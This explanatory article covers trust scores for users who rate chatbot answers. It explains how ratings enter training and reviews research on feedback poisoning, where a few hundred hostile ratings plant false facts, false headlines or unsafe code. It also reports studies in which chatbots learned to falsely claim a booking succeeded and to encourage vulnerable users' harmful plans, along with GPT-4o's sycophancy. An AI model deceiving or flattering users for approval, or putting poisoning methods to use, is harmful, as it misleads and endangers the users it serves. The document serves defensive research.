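# Trust scoring of users and sessions to down-weight suspicious feedback in model training

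## How user ratings enter training and what a trust score does to them

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some developers train their models partly on these ratings. Feedback here means any rating, vote, label or report that a user gives on a system's output. Most feedback is sincere, but anyone with an account can submit it, and a few hundred hostile ratings can be enough to change a model. Feedback poisoning means submitting feedback to make the trained model behave the way the submitter wants.

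A trust score is a number that helps defend against suspicious feedback by estimating how reliable the feedback from one user, account or session is. A session is one continuous stretch of use, with or without a lasting account. Training then down-weights doubtful feedback by multiplying its contribution by a number below one, or by zero to remove it.

Giving more weight to feedback from people with a good reputation predates chatbots. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed it for online marketplaces. Few AI developers publish how they score the people who rate their models, so much of the evidence comes from research prototypes, a public leaderboard and older systems for reporting spam and false news.

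### From a button to a changed model

The fullest public account of how user ratings enter training comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama language models on the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message.

The first step is to log records that each hold up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the model's response and a label of 1 if the user left a heart or 0 if not. Users leave a heart on about 0.1% of messages, so the team built a set of a million examples in which hearts made up 10%. This raises the share of both hostile and sincere hearts roughly a hundredfold over raw traffic.

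The next step is filtering, where a trust score would naturally apply. Meta's team worried that users rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one, and tried to screen out such examples with a small safety classifier, but the gain was marginal. The team then kept the data largely unfiltered, including adversarial examples, and relied on a separate safety signal later in training.

The team used these records to train a reward model, which predicts how well people would rate a new output. In the last stage, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers to a prompt, the reward models scored them, and the team used the selected answer to update the chatbot. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and the predicted heart 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the variant. In a live test with at least a million prompts per variant, the two variants trained with the heart score received 9.7% and 28% more hearts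 than the baseline.

The 28% model also said goodbye too often, because people tend to leave hearts when a conversation ends. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its responses, against 0.72% for the baseline, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. The effect of sincere users' ratings passed through every stage and changed the model's behaviour without any attacker. A coordinated group of raters could change it the same way.

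### Bradley-Terry, DPO and KTO

Preference training is the general name for adjusting a model so that outputs people rated well become likelier and outputs they rated badly become less likely. Often the raw material is a pair of answers from which a person picks one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such picks into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden quality r, and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

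P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. A developer fits a reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, so every false choice shifts the scores a little.

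The reward model is optional. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, known as DPO, showed how to train on the pairs directly. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B:

loss = −log σ( β·log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β·log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β controls how closely the model stays to that copy. The formula is Bradley-Terry again, with the log ratio in place of quality. Each update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, and the update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. This is efficient when the data is honest, but a deliberately reversed vote looks the same as a ranking mistake by the model, so it produces an update close to full size.

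A thumbs-up on a single answer has no partner to compare it with. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for that case and named it after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, whose work on gains and losses inspired it:

loss = λ·[1 − σ( s·β·(log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − z₀) )]

The sign s is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model overall, and λ sets how much each type of rating counts. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, for example, the paper recommends a λ of 10 to 15 for the thumbs-up and 1 for the thumbs-down.

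KTO has some built-in resistance to bad labels, because the training update shrinks towards zero as a rating more strongly contradicts what the model already predicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this screens out mislabelled examples but can also discard difficult examples that are labelled correctly. The protection doesn't depend on who gave the rating, and it would do little to stop an attacker who picks borderline answers, where updates are largest.

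### Applying the weight

Each of these methods yields a loss for every rated item i. A trust score enters as a weight on that loss:

L = Σ w(u)·loss(i) / Σ w(u)

where w(u) is the trust weight of the user u who rated item i. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ratings are hostile. With equal weights they supply 10% of the total. If the hostile raters have a weight of 0.1 and everyone else has 1, their share falls to 10 parts in 910, or 1.1%. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the scale of the loss steady, so only relative trust matters: halving everybody's weight changes nothing.

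The formula doesn't limit how much influence an account can gain by submitting many ratings. It applies the weight to each rating, so a fully trusted account that submitted 500 ratings still has 500 times the influence of one that submitted a single rating.

Down-weighting is a compromise between removing suspicious ratings and counting them in full. Removal stops a hostile rater completely, but it also discards the ratings of every false positive, an honest user whom the system treats as suspicious. At a weight of 0.1, the honest user's ratings still have some influence, but twenty hostile accounts have as much influence as two accounts at full weight.

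A bolder option is to invert the feedback and read a thumbs-up from a known saboteur as a thumbs-down. *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2011) gives the statistical case for this. A rater's score is the share of good items they mark as good, plus the share of bad items they mark as bad, minus one, with the result squared. A rater who is right 90% of the time on both scores 0.64. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to 70% of items regardless of quality scores zero, because 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. A rater who is wrong 90% of the time on both also scores 0.64, because flipping the labels recovers all the information.

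Experiments on preference data lend some support to this, although they flip individual labels rather than all of a user's labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) treated most labels as wrong in the tenth of the data with the smallest average preference difference, and found that flipping or softening them reduced the harm. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on two public datasets and flipped the labels it disagreed with, 25% of one set and 20% of the other. Models trained with DPO on the flipped labels improved more than models trained on the originals. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a gentler method, estimating how likely each label is to have been reversed and building that probability into the loss.

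All this work deals mainly with noise, and inversion looks much riskier against an adversary. A saboteur who works out that the system reverses his votes can vote backwards to get the result he wants, which he couldn't do if his votes had zero weight. The predictions of a reward model trained on poisoned labels may also well match those labels.

### Evidence for a score

Test items with known answers give the clearest evidence of whether a user's ratings can be trusted. Crowdsourcing firms have long mixed such items into real work. A chatbot's users choose their own conversations, so a developer would have to add the test, for instance by asking users to choose between a sound answer and an obviously broken one.

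Raters can be scored by their agreement with other raters, without known correct answers. The standard procedure starts from the majority vote on each item, measures how well each rater matches it, recomputes the consensus with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats. This requires several people to rate the same item, but in a private chat usually only one person sees the response.

That leaves agreement with a model's prediction as the practical substitute. Cleanlab's *Improve Consensus Labels for Multiannotator Data* documents an open-source tool that scores each rater using both the other raters and a trained classifier. Relying on a model's predictions risks making the model the standard of truth. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge model correctly ranked original responses above deliberately corrupted ones, but it also ranked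 responses made without user feedback above those made with it. A user with a valid complaint could get a lower trust score for disagreeing with such a judge.

Raw agreement can also overstate how useful a rater is. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are good, a person who presses thumbs-up on every answer is right 90% of the time, but their ratings don't help the developer tell good answers from bad ones. Raykar and Yu's formula gives that person a score of zero.

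Some behaviour is suspicious even when no one knows the correct rating, such as repeating the same rating or prompt, giving ratings unrelated to the conversation, or judging a long answer within a second. Account facts, such as the account's age or a verified phone number, are even weaker evidence about any particular rating. They are useful because faking them takes an attacker some effort or money, though often not much, but they also count against honest people who have no phone of their own.

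### Why a score needs a history

Three agreements out of three and 300 out of 300 are both 100%, and nobody should trust them equally. The usual remedy is to start every user with a few imaginary ratings:

score = (agreements + a) / (ratings + a + b)

With a = b = 2, a new user starts at 0.5. A record of three out of three gives 5/7, or 0.71, and 300 out of 300 gives 302/304, or 0.99. Jøsang and Ismail used a = b = 1 and derived the formula from the beta distribution, whose standard deviation measures how uncertain each estimate is. In the examples above, it is about 0.16 after three ratings and 0.005 after 300. Raykar and Yu dealt with the same problem by ranking raters on the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so that a short perfect record could not top the list.

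The starting value a/(a + b) should reflect the base rate of malicious or careless users, which developers rarely know. A value that is too low down-weights every honest newcomer's feedback too heavily, while one that is too high gives throwaway accounts nearly full influence from the start.

*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system that applies this kind of estimate to the items people vote on, which are notes that coding agents share inside a company. A well-documented new note starts at 7.0 out of 10, and four unanimous votes in its favour raise it only to 7.71. The system allows one vote per identity in each channel, which limits each person to one vote per channel as long as each identity belongs to a different person.

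A Sybil attack breaks that assumption because one person gains influence by controlling many accounts that look independent. In account rotation, the attacker abandons accounts or switches between them so that no single one builds up a suspicious record. If the trust score is used directly as the weight, an account that submits 300 false ratings ends with a score of 2/304, and all its ratings together count for about two. If the attacker spreads the same 300 ratings over 100 accounts, three each, every account ends with a score of 2/7, and the ratings together count for about 86. A separate body of theory covers how little influence a system can give new accounts.

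An anonymous session has this weakness by default. It may contain only one rating, which moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 at best. There is no account age to check, and closing the window erases any record, so the score can be based only on the conversation.

Long histories can also be misleading. Jøsang and Ismail describe how fraudsters on eBay built up good ratings through honest sales and mutual praise, then tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Jøsang and Ismail's solution was a forgetting factor, which shrinks old evidence a little each time new evidence arrives. Without forgetting, an account with 300 agreements falls back to a trust score of 0.5 only after 300 disagreements. If each new rating shrinks the earlier ones by 1%, it takes about 67.

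### Malice, carelessness and dissent

Both careless and malicious raters can receive low trust scores. Careless raters pay little attention to the answer, so their ratings mostly add noise rather than push the model in a particular direction. Malicious raters try to change the model's behavior, and may do so on one narrow topic while rating accurately everywhere else, which gives them higher average agreement than careless raters. Down-weighting by average agreement therefore works much better against carelessness than against a targeted attack.

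Honest dissenters disagree because they want something different from the system. Han and colleagues turned to user feedback because users' goals and values often differ from those of the experts whom developers hire to rate answers. A trust score that rewards agreement with those experts would again favour the experts' goals and values over the users'. The choice of loss function also affects whose preferences the model learns. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when raters contradict each other, KTO (with equal weights on both types of rating) moves the model towards the majority's answer, while DPO can in bad cases end up favouring the minority's.

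Sincere dissenters and saboteurs both disagree with other raters, so agreement alone isn't enough to distinguish them. A sensible precaution is to score users only on questions with a settled answer, such as whether a piece of code runs, and not on matters of taste. Inverting a dissenter's feedback would be the worst error, because training would then count a sincere opinion as its opposite.

### What developers have disclosed

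OpenAI's most detailed disclosure about user ratings came after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The company withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it confirmed that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced a new reward signal built from those ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. A trust score would probably not have helped, because the users who liked the agreeable answers were sincere.

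When a user rates a response, OpenAI and Anthropic may train on the whole conversation as well as the rating. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in August 2026, a person who has opted out of training can still send feedback, and OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation attached to it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out similar terms for consumers, under which the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The commercial edition of the same document rules out training on business customers' data by default but makes an exception for submitted feedback, and an organisation's owners can switch the feedback buttons off.

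Anthropic also separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the person's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it also removes the link needed to build a user's rating history. A developer could calculate a trust score before separating the feedback from the ID, then pass on only the score. Anthropic does not say whether it does this, and neither company's policy describes a trust score for raters.

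## What a few hundred hostile ratings can do to a model

A person who can only type prompts and rate the answers can plant a false claim in a language model that trains on those ratings. Hilel, Choshen and colleagues at MIT and IBM Research showed this on a small open model in *LLM Hypnosis* (July 2025, later revised).

Hilel and colleagues describe an attack in which a user leads the chatbot to give a false statement in some answers and a harmless one in others, then rates the answers so that training favours the false one. Most earlier poisoning studies let the attacker write or edit the responses in the training data, but ordinary users can only rate what the chatbot produces. Hilel and colleagues also challenged two assumptions. Developers had some reason to think that many honest ratings would drown out a few hostile ones, and that preference training changes a model's tone more than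 its knowledge.

### False facts, false headlines and unsafe code

The main experiment used Zephyr-7B, a model far less capable than today's leading chatbots. The team trained it with KTO on 2,000 rated items, 200 of them hostile. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users' ratings.

The team then gave the model questions with two possible answers, one containing the planted claim and one harmless. An attack counted as successful on a question if the model gave the planted claim the higher probability. For claims about an invented animal, the success rate rose from 5% before training to 51% or 65%, depending on the variant of the attack. At 51%, the model favoured the planted claim about as often as the harmless answer. An attacker who could write the training responses directly reached 97%.

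The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed around 60%. A developer who checked only general ability after an update would miss the damage.

The team also planted four false financial headlines, including one about an emergency interest-rate rise by the US Federal Reserve. With 250 to 1,000 hostile items, the model favoured the false headline in roughly 75% to 87% of tests. It already did so in about 27% to 34% of tests with no hostile items, which Hilel and colleagues put down to a small model's tendency to make things up.

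In a programming test, the attack taught the model to favour code that skips a security check when connecting to a financial service. The attack's success rate rose from at most 3% to 53%. Hilel and colleagues conclude that a few hundred hostile ratings are enough to do this, but their experiment used 2,000, or 40% of its 5,000 items.

### Open-ended answers and DPO

A model can assign a slightly higher probability to a false sentence than to a true one and still never write the false one in an answer. For the revised version of the study, the team therefore asked open-ended questions and had GPT-4o judge the replies. Repeating the planted claim made up 70% of the score, and subtler signs of influence made up 30%. A reply counted as poisoned if it scored 0.4 or above, so it had to repeat the claim at least in part.

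The attack was weak on this test, changing open-ended answers about invented facts only at very high volumes. With 5,000 hostile items in a set of 10,000, the success rate was 16%. The team also had to switch to three passes over the data at a lower learning rate for these runs, because the model otherwise tended to collapse. Few users will ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements, so the 16% is probably a better guide to what they would notice than the 65%.

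The team also tested a second model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and repeated the basic experiments with DPO in place of KTO. With DPO the highest success rate was 11%. In the revised abstract of *LLM Hypnosis*, on the website of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, the team concludes that the weakness isn't specific to one loss. The results support a more modest conclusion, that the attack has some effect with DPO but much less than with KTO.

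That isn't enough evidence to treat DPO as a defence. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used DPO for its main experiments and poisoned 3% of a preference dataset so that models would mention a chosen brand, politician or political topic whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Across 22 models, the average rise in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point to 82. The attacker could rewrite the preferred response, which a chatbot user can't do. Still, the results varied so much between models trained on the same poison that it is risky to generalise from one or two of them.

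### The number of hostile ratings and their share

Hilel and colleagues argue that the absolute number of hostile items matters more than their share of the training data. Their evidence comes from the false headlines. They varied the hostile items from 0 to 1,000 and the ordinary items from 0 to 10,000, with 240 training runs for each combination. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Ordinary items | Hostile items | Hostile share | Model favours false headline |
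|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 26.75% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 33% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 73% |

In the revised version, the team wrongly describes the 73% result as coming from a ratio of 1:100. The numbers in the first version show 1,000 hostile items among 10,000 ordinary ones, which is 1:10, or one item in every eleven. The team also tested 1:100, with 100 hostile items among 10,000 ordinary ones, but the 73% doesn't come from that test. The error makes the attack appear to need only a tenth as many hostile items as the experiment used.

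The broader argument still holds in a weaker form. Cutting the share almost fourfold, from 33% to 9%, reduced the gain over the starting point by about 30%, from 58 percentage points to 41. The test also favored the attacker, because Zephyr had already been trained on UltraFeedback and had little left to learn from those items. Fresh ratings from honest users who asked about the same companies and statistics might have counteracted the attack more strongly.

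The training procedure helps explain why dilution did so little. The team went through the data once, updating the model after every 33 items. With 2,000 ordinary and 1,000 hostile items, there were about 91 updates with 11 hostile items in each. With 10,000 ordinary items, there were about 333 updates with three hostile items in each. The model trains on all 1,000 hostile items in either case, and the extra ordinary data only spreads them over more updates.

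Small numbers of poisoned examples also worked in larger experiments outside preference training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

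None of this involved ratings. Souly and colleagues also kept their trigger phrases out of the clean data, so clean examples could do little to counteract what the model learned from the poisoned ones. Clean examples have more opportunity to counteract a false claim about the Federal Reserve, because honest users ask about it too.

Fu and colleagues poisoned part of an existing preference dataset and found that the effect of an attack grows log-linearly with the poisoned share. A larger share also meant a larger number of poisoned examples, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters.

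Adding clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written in reply to prompts without the name, the second model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. By contrast with the ordinary lists, the model learned to associate German with the name.

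The result depended on the kind of clean data. When general instruction data replaced the ordinary lists, the rate fell back to 0%. With 100,000 ordinary lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. The same share of poisoned examples could teach the behaviour in a large training set and fail to in a small one, so neither the number nor the share was enough to predict the result. This was also ordinary fine-tuning, without ratings, but it suggests that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of feedback by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

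The way a developer collects ratings can also determine whether the hostile share of ratings matters. A popular chatbot may gather many more ratings than its developer uses. If the developer draws one million ratings at random from a pool of ten million, about 25 of an attacker's 250 will be included. In that case, additional honest ratings in the pool protect the model, because they reduce the number of hostile ratings that reach the training set. Hilel and colleagues put every hostile rating into the training set, which is the worst case for the developer.

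### What a weight of 0.1 would do

If a trust score identifies the attacker's accounts and gives them a weight of 0.1, 250 hostile ratings have the effect of 25, assuming weights act like counts. An effective count of 25 falls between the tested values of 10 and 100 in the main experiment, well below the range in which Hilel and colleagues report their strongest results. With enough accounts, the attacker could restore the original effect by submitting 2,500 ratings.

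This equivalence is an assumption. Hilel and colleagues did not test trust scores or any other form of down-weighting. They acknowledge that commercial developers may already filter out such feedback.

There is evidence that changing the weight of training examples can affect a model differently from changing their number. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs while giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the results early in training. After many passes over the data, the effect had largely vanished, and networks trained with very different class weights classified the test images in much the same way, but removing examples from one class had a lasting effect.

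The effect of down-weighting can fade during training because a large network can eventually fit every example, including those with low weights. Weights influence which examples a network fits poorly when it can't fit them all, so they matter less when it can. A hostile rating with a weight of 0.1 still pushes the model in the wrong direction, only more slowly, and enough repetition can make up the difference. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading in a replication with simple networks and images.

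The problem is probably milder for preference training. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model, training with the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, instead of the usual three or four. Hilel and colleagues made only one pass in their main experiments, and weights should still have much of their effect at that stage. Byrd and Lipton also found that a penalty on large parameters, a common training technique, restored part of the effect. However, they weighted whole classes of images, so their results don't give an exact figure for hostile ratings.

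A developer could randomly keep about 25 of the 250 ratings and discard the rest, instead of multiplying the loss on all 250 by 0.1. The model would then train on only about 25 ratings, so the developer wouldn't have to assume that 250 down-weighted ratings have the same effect as 25. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compared the two techniques as ways to rebalance a biased dataset. They are statistically equivalent, but sampling worked better when the model learned from small random batches, as language models do.

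Even where a weight acts exactly like a count, a tenfold cut in weight needn't produce a tenfold cut in harm. Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a simple regression model in which this is easy to see:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

L is the strength of the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training set has p poisoned and n clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If a is 50 and c is 1,500, the team's illustrative values, then 5,000 poisoned examples among 100,000 closely matching clean ones give an L of 0.76. Weighting the poisoned examples at 0.1 makes them equivalent to 500 and lowers L to 0.25, so about a third of the effect remains after a 90% cut in weight.

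### Honest ratings that do harm

Feedback from sincere users can also damage a model. Sincere thumbs-up ratings helped cause the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

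The update included a reward signal built from users' ratings, and it also made better use of fresher data and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had made the model more flattering. It also found that memory could make the flattery worse in some cases.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the flattery before launch. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time.

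A trust score that detects malice doesn't help when users are sincere. A score based on agreement between users could have made things worse, because people who enjoyed the flattery would have agreed with one another, and anyone who rated it down would have looked unreliable.

The fault also lay in the balance between user ratings and the main reward signal, which user weights don't change. Trust scores only adjust how much users count relative to one another, so they have no effect if every user is equally sincere. The remedy for this kind of failure is to limit the total weight of user ratings, as Meta's team did with its predicted hearts.

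Experiments from the year before had produced far more serious harm from sincere feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on ratings from users simulated by another language model, over many cycles of conversation, rating and training. The chatbot began with normal safety training, but within a few cycles it had learned harmful ways to get a thumbs-up.

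In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users tended to respond badly when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users confided in the chatbot about problems such as drug use or violent urges. Those who wanted encouragement rewarded the chatbot for giving it, so it learned to encourage them.

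The team then made only 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible to such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller fractions. The resulting model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

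Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, partly for ethical reasons, and real users may reward such behaviour less reliably. But their argument requires only that a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones, which is plausible for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Filtering out harmful exchanges with GPT-4o-mini before training helped only partly. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter often missed. In the conversations about personal problems, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned the behaviour from borderline examples that got through. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set.

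Scoring the users would face a more basic problem, because none of them is trying to corrupt the model. In the booking task, no user can see that the tool failed, so their ratings agree and a score based on consensus would mark them all as reliable. The susceptible 2% would also look like good raters by most measures. They write about their own lives, their ratings fit the conversation, and they could easily pass a test of telling a sound answer from a broken one. A developer who identified them could reduce the harm by down-weighting their feedback, but the score would then measure vulnerability rather than malice, and it would discount these users' complaints when the chatbot treated them badly.

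## Scoring the people who report spam and false news

Email companies faced dishonest user feedback long before chatbots existed. A "report spam" click can train a filter to block the same message for everyone else, and a "not spam" click can let it through. Spammers therefore have a reason to submit false reports, and by the early 2000s at least one company was scoring the people who reported. These older systems are the best record of trust scores in everyday use, although their operators published few results.

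### How Cloudmark's reporters earn trust

The anti-spam company Cloudmark grew out of Vipul's Razor, a free program from 1998 that let the first people to receive a spam message warn everyone else. *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems*, a 2005 ACM Queue article by Cloudmark co-founder Vipul Ved Prakash and researcher Adam O'Donnell, describes the company's system. Cloudmark's white paper *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, written when the service filtered mail for some 180 million people, gives a fuller account.

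When a user marks a message as spam, the system reduces the message to a fingerprint, a code of 14 to 20 bytes. Slightly altered copies of a message should produce the same fingerprint, so that reports about them are counted together. The system then combines the votes on that fingerprint with the voters' trust scores to calculate its confidence that the message is spam. Once the confidence passes a threshold, the system adds the fingerprint to a shared catalogue, and every user's software blocks matching mail.

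A "spam" vote counts as +1 and a "not spam" vote as −1, each weighted by the reporter's trust score. If the system simply added up the weighted votes, two reporters with trust scores of 10 who voted "spam" would outweigh fifteen reporters with scores of 1 who voted "not spam", by 20 to 15. Cloudmark uses a variation on its published formula to make attacks harder, and does not disclose the details.

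New reporters start with a trust score of zero. At launch, only a few hand-picked people had high scores. Whenever highly trusted reporters confirm that a message is spam, the system gives a small reward to one of the people who reported it first. Someone who reports often and correctly eventually becomes trusted and helps determine who else becomes trusted. Reporters lose more for disagreeing with the trusted majority than they gain for agreeing with it.

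New accounts start with a score of zero, rather than 0.5 as in Jøsang and Ismail's system, so even a thousand of them have no influence. An email company can safely ignore newcomers because a spam campaign reaches so many people that some trusted reporter will usually see it too.

Errors are also easy to reverse. If trusted users vote "not spam" on a blocked message, its confidence can drop below the threshold, and the system removes its fingerprint from the catalogue within seconds. The trust scores of the people who wrongly reported the message then fall.

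Some fingerprints kept crossing the threshold in both directions. They usually belonged to newsletters and mass mailings that some recipients wanted and others didn't. Cloudmark made the system detect this pattern and mark such messages as contested. The shared catalogue then doesn't classify them as spam or legitimate, and each recipient's software classifies them by other criteria.

Cloudmark argues that an attacker would have to report spam honestly for a long time to win trust for even one account, and would quickly lose it by voting dishonestly. This reasoning is sound for accounts that start with no trust, but Cloudmark gives no measurements to support it. The score is also circular because it measures agreement with people who earned their own trust by agreeing with the original hand-picked group. If the whole trusted group shared a mistake, it would look like accuracy.

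### A published formula, and what an attacker would need

Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, set out a similar system in full, partly because Cloudmark had disclosed so little. Trust scores run from 0 to 1 and change as follows:

after a reward: new trust = trust + α·(1 − trust)

after a penalty: new trust = trust − β·trust

A message counts as spam once the combined trust of the trusted users who reported it passes a threshold. A user can earn a reward by being among the first to report a message that the trusted group then identifies as spam. A user receives a penalty for voting "not spam" on a message the group has already judged to be spam. Users can earn at most one reward per period, such as a day, but receive a penalty for every wrong vote.

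The formulas determine how long an attacker must behave well to gain trust. After n rewards, a new account has a trust score of 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If α is 0.1 and the system trusts only accounts above 0.9, a new account needs 22 rewarded days. With β at 0.9, a single wrong vote cuts a score of 0.95 to 0.095, and the account needs another 21 rewarded days to recover. Under the looser settings the team used on real data, with α at 0.3 and a trust threshold of 0.3, a new account needs only two rewarded days.

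The number of accounts an attacker would need depends on the spam threshold, which the team set at 0.2% of the number of trusted users. With 34,803 trusted users, the size of the largest group in the study, the threshold is about 70 points of trust. Reaching it would take about 70 accounts with perfect scores, or about 230 that had only just passed the trust threshold of 0.3.

Spammers can also exploit a reward for the first reporter, because a spammer always knows about his own campaign before anyone else. He can send a message, report it at once from his other accounts and collect the rewards. Zheleva and colleagues noticed this and suggested rewarding a random selection of early reporters instead, but their experiments on real data used the simpler rule.

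Those experiments replayed 30 days of reports from a large email provider, about 1.5 million "spam" and 30,000 "not spam" reports a day, all on mail that the provider's filter had misjudged. The team built trusted groups from users with good records, let the groups grow under the formulas, and combined them. The combined group made up less than 1% of the provider's accounts, but 43.8% of the known spam campaigns that had slipped past the filter were reported by at least one member. Trusted users also reported faster, sending 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the message, compared with 83.5% for everyone else.

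The 43.8% figure overstates what a real system would cover, because it counts a campaign as caught after one trusted report. Any real system would require more than one, and coverage fell sharply when the team did so. The formulas also added little, since the starting groups, which the team had picked from past records, already covered 40.8%. Nobody had labelled the legitimate mail, so the team couldn't measure how often trusted users would have blocked messages that people wanted.

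The replay contained no known attackers, so the team also simulated 1,000 users, of whom 15% were malicious. Malicious users reported more actively than honest ones and mixed some correct reports with their false ones to build up trust. These are four of the nine combinations of settings the team tried, all with a trust threshold of 0.9:

| Reward rate α | Penalty rate β | Malicious share of trusted group | Honest users in trusted group |
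|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |

With quick rewards and mild penalties, malicious users made up almost as large a share of the trusted group as of the whole population, so the score barely filtered them out. The strictest settings kept out every attacker but also excluded 22% of honest users, because they sometimes made mistakes too. Slow rewards with mild penalties seem to offer the best trade-off in the table.

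All these results depend on how patient the attackers are. When Zheleva and colleagues made the malicious users report correctly more often, more of them entered the trusted group even under the strictest settings. If an attacker votes honestly until the day of the attack, the formulas have no earlier dishonest votes to penalise.

### Hijacked accounts that voted "not spam"

Spammers avoided the slow work of building up trust by taking over other people's accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found spammers using bots, or automated programs, to control large collections of hijacked accounts. The bots sent spam and also voted "not spam" on spam that arrived in those accounts. The filter treated these votes as evidence that the mail was legitimate, which let the spammers' servers keep sending for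 longer.

"Not spam" votes are an attractive target because honest users cast few of them. At the provider that Zheleva and colleagues studied, a thousand hijacked accounts casting 30 votes each would have matched a day's "not spam" reports in the sample. Any rare form of chatbot feedback would be an attractive target for the same reason, including the hearts that Meta's users leave on about one message in a thousand.

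A hijacked account also keeps its owner's history. It may be years old and have a verified phone number and a good reporting record, so a score based on any of these would start out too high. Once the score falls, it penalizes the owner for votes that someone else cast.

Ramachandran and colleagues clustered accounts by the mail they voted for together instead of judging each account separately. A provider learns very little from one "not spam" vote on an obscure sender, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation when hundreds of unconnected accounts vote this way for the same obscure senders. The underlying reason, according to Ramachandran's doctoral thesis, *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (2011), is that a bot can't act independently of the other bots in its network. Spreading votes over many accounts gives a clustering method more evidence, even though it weakens a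 score based on individual history.

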